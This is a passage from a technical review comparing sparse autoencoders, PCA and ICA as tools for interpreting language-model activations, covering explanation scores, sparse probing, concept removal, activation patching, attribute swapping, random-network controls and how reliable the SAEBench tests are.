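In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published the first large comparison of explanation scores. They scored 150 features per method on small Pythia models, using SAEs with twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than principal components, neurons and random directions, but the lead shrank with depth. SAEs and ICA scored about the same in layer 4, and SAEs were barely ahead in the final layer.

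These results are now mostly of historical interest. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations, fewer than they used for the SAEs and PCA. They also suggest that the SAEs' shrinking lead in later layers may be due more to the scoring than to the SAEs, since features in those layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, which the scorer was not given.

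Later results on a larger model still favour SAEs over PCA. *SAEBench* scored Gemma Scope SAEs with the 14-passage test, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and found them significantly more interpretable than principal components, MLP neurons or the coordinates of the residual stream. The test suits SAEs, though, because the judge has to identify which passages activate a unit, and a principal component has a nonzero score on almost every token. PCA may score lower partly because it has no threshold below which a component counts as inactive.

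Liu and Han sampled 50 converged ICA components from each of their three models. Expert annotators looked at each component's strongest examples, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored about −22 on that word in two sentences. When the annotator replaced the word with "when" or "through", the score fell to about 1 in magnitude. Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence and only 8 were unclear. In 54 cases, the label was mainly about a single word.

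A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 confident labels and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This check was not blind, because the expert saw the original labels. The audit sampled only components that had converged and labelled only the stronger side of each one. It shows that people can describe most ICA components. The audit didn't include principal components or SAE latents, so it doesn't show that people would do worse with those.

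### Detecting known concepts

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to recognise a concept that researchers chose in advance. *SAEBench* uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in a given language. For each task, it averages each unit's activations over each text, picks the $K$ units whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear classifier on those units.

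Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B averaged 72.2% accuracy with one latent and 85.2% with five. Residual stream coordinates gave about 65% in *SAEBench*. SAEs also beat PCA, and their lead grew substantially as $K$ rose from 1 to 5.

Liu and Han added ICA to this test. They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers in each of their three models. Because ICA and PCA scores can be negative, they split each component into a positive and a negative half so the classifier could choose either. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training.

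ICA detects concepts better than PCA even though both methods are linear, use no labels, and can't have more components than dimensions. When both keep the full number of components, they span the same space and differ mainly in their axes. PCA's weakness therefore comes partly from its poor choice of axes, which a better linear method can fix without an overcomplete dictionary.

The tests cover a small number of broad concepts, such as professions, topics and languages, so they don't show that ICA finds as many features as an SAE. A basis of about 2,000 components could include most of these concepts and still miss thousands of rarer features that a large SAE represents.

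PCA also trailed SAEs and most other methods on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

### Removing a concept

Liu and Han also compared ICA with public SAEs using targeted probe perturbation (TPP). This test starts with a classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. It finds the units most relevant to one class, sets them to zero and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is high if the loss is large for the chosen class and small for the others. ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of units.

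Dictionary size may explain some of this. Removing 20 features takes out 0.9% of the 2,304 ICA components but only 0.1% of the 16,384 SAE latents. If the SAE has split a profession across many narrow latents, most of them will remain.

There is also good reason to distrust TPP. Chanin found that when the test removed 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell as SAEs trained longer, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse if the scores were accurate. Repeating the test on one fixed SAE with different random seeds gave an average score of 0.094 for 50 latents, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single runs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score itself, for the difference to be reliable. ICA's TPP result is therefore weak evidence that ICA isolates concepts better than an SAE.

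### Patching a model's activations

The earliest causal comparison of PCA and SAEs used the two-name task that Makelov and colleagues also studied, with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on one such sentence and on a second version with a different name in place of "Bob". They then changed the residual stream of the first run, at layer 11, to make the output match the second. If $s_j$ and $s'_j$ are the scores of latent $j$ at one token in the two runs, the patched activation is

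$$x + \sum_{j \in G} (s'_j - s_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the atom and $G$ is the set of latents to patch. An automated search ordered the latents so that the most effective came first. The principal components went through the same procedure.

The SAEs needed fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations than PCA did to bring the output equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't do better than PCA in this way, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity rather than from learning a dictionary.

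PCA does better than SAEs when we patch every component or latent. Patching all the principal components at every token replaces the whole activation and reproduces the target output exactly, but patching every SAE latent leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unpatched. The SAEs with the strongest sparsity penalties stayed furthest from the target.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

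A more demanding test is to change one fact about an entity without changing the rest. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces part of the model's activation on a prompt about Paris with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If the replaced part represents only the continent, the model should now output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

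The comparison used Llama2-7B and five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. PCA and SAEs don't show which of their units represent an attribute, so a linear classifier was used to select the units needed to predict it. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity.

| Method | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts | Training labels |
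|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | none |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | none |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | none |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | attributes |
| Mask over coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | desired outputs |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 | desired outputs |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | desired outputs |

Neither unsupervised method, PCA or the SAE, beat an intervention that does nothing, which would score close to 50. Such an intervention would never change the chosen attribute, but the others would nearly always stay the same because the model answers most of these prompts correctly. The SAE scored much higher than PCA, which did no better than replacing the whole activation.

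DAS, the strongest approach, is itself a low-rank method. It learns a matrix $Q$ with $k$ orthonormal columns and replaces the part of the activation in their span:

$$x_B + QQ^\top(x_A - x_B).$$

PCA would use the same formula with principal components as the columns of $Q$. DAS instead trains $Q$ so that the swap produces the desired output, and the multi-task version also penalises changes to the other attributes. Its subspaces used about 160 of the 4,096 dimensions (4%). A linear subspace can therefore isolate an attribute fairly well, but PCA doesn't find it because it chooses directions by variance, which is the wrong criterion for this task.

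None of the methods separated certain pairs of attributes. Editing the subspace for a city's country also changed the language the model assigned to the city, and latitude and longitude stayed entangled even with multi-task training. The model may not store these attributes separately.

These scores are from 2024, and SAEs have since done better on a different version of the test. *SAEBench* learns which latents to swap from the results of the interventions instead of from a classifier. On this version, Chanin measured 70.6 for the Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model, the SAE and the attributes all changed, and choosing the latents now takes supervision. The corresponding supervised method, which learns its own subspace as well as the selection, scored 87.

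### Why causal tests give a different order

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), PCA beat SAEs in some settings of the causal tests for where a model stores a variable.

Sparse probing with $K = 1$ needs a single unit that responds to the concept and to little else, so poor axes hurt its results. A swap can use many components at once and depends only on their span, so rotating the components within that span doesn't change the intervention. PCA's ambiguity about axes then does no harm, as long as the chosen components together contain the variable and little else.

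Causal tests also tend to use narrow sets of prompts. If only a few features vary across those prompts, a few principal components can capture them all. A general-purpose SAE has to represent everything in its training text and may spread the relevant variable over latents that the selection step misses.

The SAE's reconstruction error is another possible disadvantage. Huang and colleagues point out that an SAE's scores don't fully determine the activation, whereas the other methods they tested can convert their scores back exactly. But when *SAEBench* added the missing part back in its version of the test, the test score often fell by about 2 points. One plausible reason is that the error still contains information about the original entity, which works against the swap.

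### Randomised networks and random dictionaries

A high score is easier to interpret if we know how the same method scores on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. A judge then tried to tell correctly from incorrectly highlighted tokens.

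In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised networks got similar scores in every layer tested. The gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A possible explanation is that a randomised network still passes on which token it received, and an SAE can learn to detect that token. A latent can then be accurately described as "fires on the word *river*" even if the network does nothing useful with the word. Consistent with this, latents from the randomised networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

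Explanation scores therefore measure how well a description fits a unit's activations, not whether the unit reflects anything the network learned. This caution also applies to ICA, whose components with the highest kurtosis also tend to need very little context. Repeating the human audit on a randomised model would show how many of the 127 confident labels depend on training.

As a control, *SAEBench* compared SAEs from layer 10 of a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The explanation scores differed only slightly, but the trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing. The untrained model's SAEs did about as well as the raw coordinates of the residual stream, or worse. A linear classifier on the whole residual stream reached 84% accuracy in the untrained model and 94% in the trained one, so concepts can be easy to decode even when no single latent represents them.

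A related control keeps the trained network but makes the dictionary random. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which such baselines matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. This result is a more serious problem for claims about SAE atoms. Even a random sparse dictionary can have thresholds and a large number of units, which PCA lacks, so an SAE's lead over PCA doesn't show that training found the right directions.

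### How reliable the tests are

Chanin checked six of the tests in *SAEBench* in three ways. He repeated each test on the same SAE with five random seeds and tracked the scores during training. He also trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial data with 16,384 known feature directions, and compared their test scores with how closely their atoms matched those directions.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how well the classifier recognises professions on balanced data.

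| Test | Score for one Gemma Scope SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 | could not be tested |
| Attribute swapping | 0.706 | 0.004 | could not be tested |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

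The third column covers two methods, each tested once. The sparse probing correlations are for tasks that match a single feature. Explanation scores and attribute swapping need real text or a real model, so artificial activations can't validate them.

TPP's correlation was −0.03 with 10 latents, well below the figure in the table. SCR failed more clearly. With 10 latents, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin built from the true feature directions. He recommends abandoning both tests. The most reliable alternative was sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, where differences as small as 0.004 were meaningful with one latent.

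Sparse probing can identify poor methods, but its scores can approach their maximum even when a method hasn't recovered the true features. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features in the artificial data, although the SAEs' atoms had an average cosine similarity to the true directions of only 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit compared SAEs with one another, and small differences between similar SAEs were the hardest to measure. Different tests ranked SAEs that differed in only one setting almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs. Comparisons between PCA and SAEs involve larger differences, so noise is less of a concern.

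The best-supported of these results is that SAEs and ICA outperform PCA in sparse probing, a test that tracks true quality in artificial data and distinguishes trained from untrained networks. SAEs also consistently outperform PCA in explanation scores, but this supports only the narrower claim that their units are easier to describe. ICA's lead over SAEs on TPP is weak evidence until someone reproduces it with a better test.

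### Where supervised methods rank

If labels are available, simple supervised methods are usually the better choice. In attribute swapping, every method that trained on desired outputs beat PCA and the SAE. Chanin also cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with logistic regression. The SAE-based classifiers did worse when training data were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data, although a good set of features should have helped in these conditions.

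The results for steering are similar. In AxBench, steering with SAE latents was less effective than prompting or difference-in-means. Researchers at Google DeepMind also reported disappointing results in 2025 from using SAEs on a safety-related probing task.

All these comparisons start with a concept that somebody has already named and labelled, so they are a weaker test of how well a method finds features that nobody thought to look for. Finding such features is the main reason to use PCA, ICA or an SAE. *SAEBench* acknowledges that its supervised tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.
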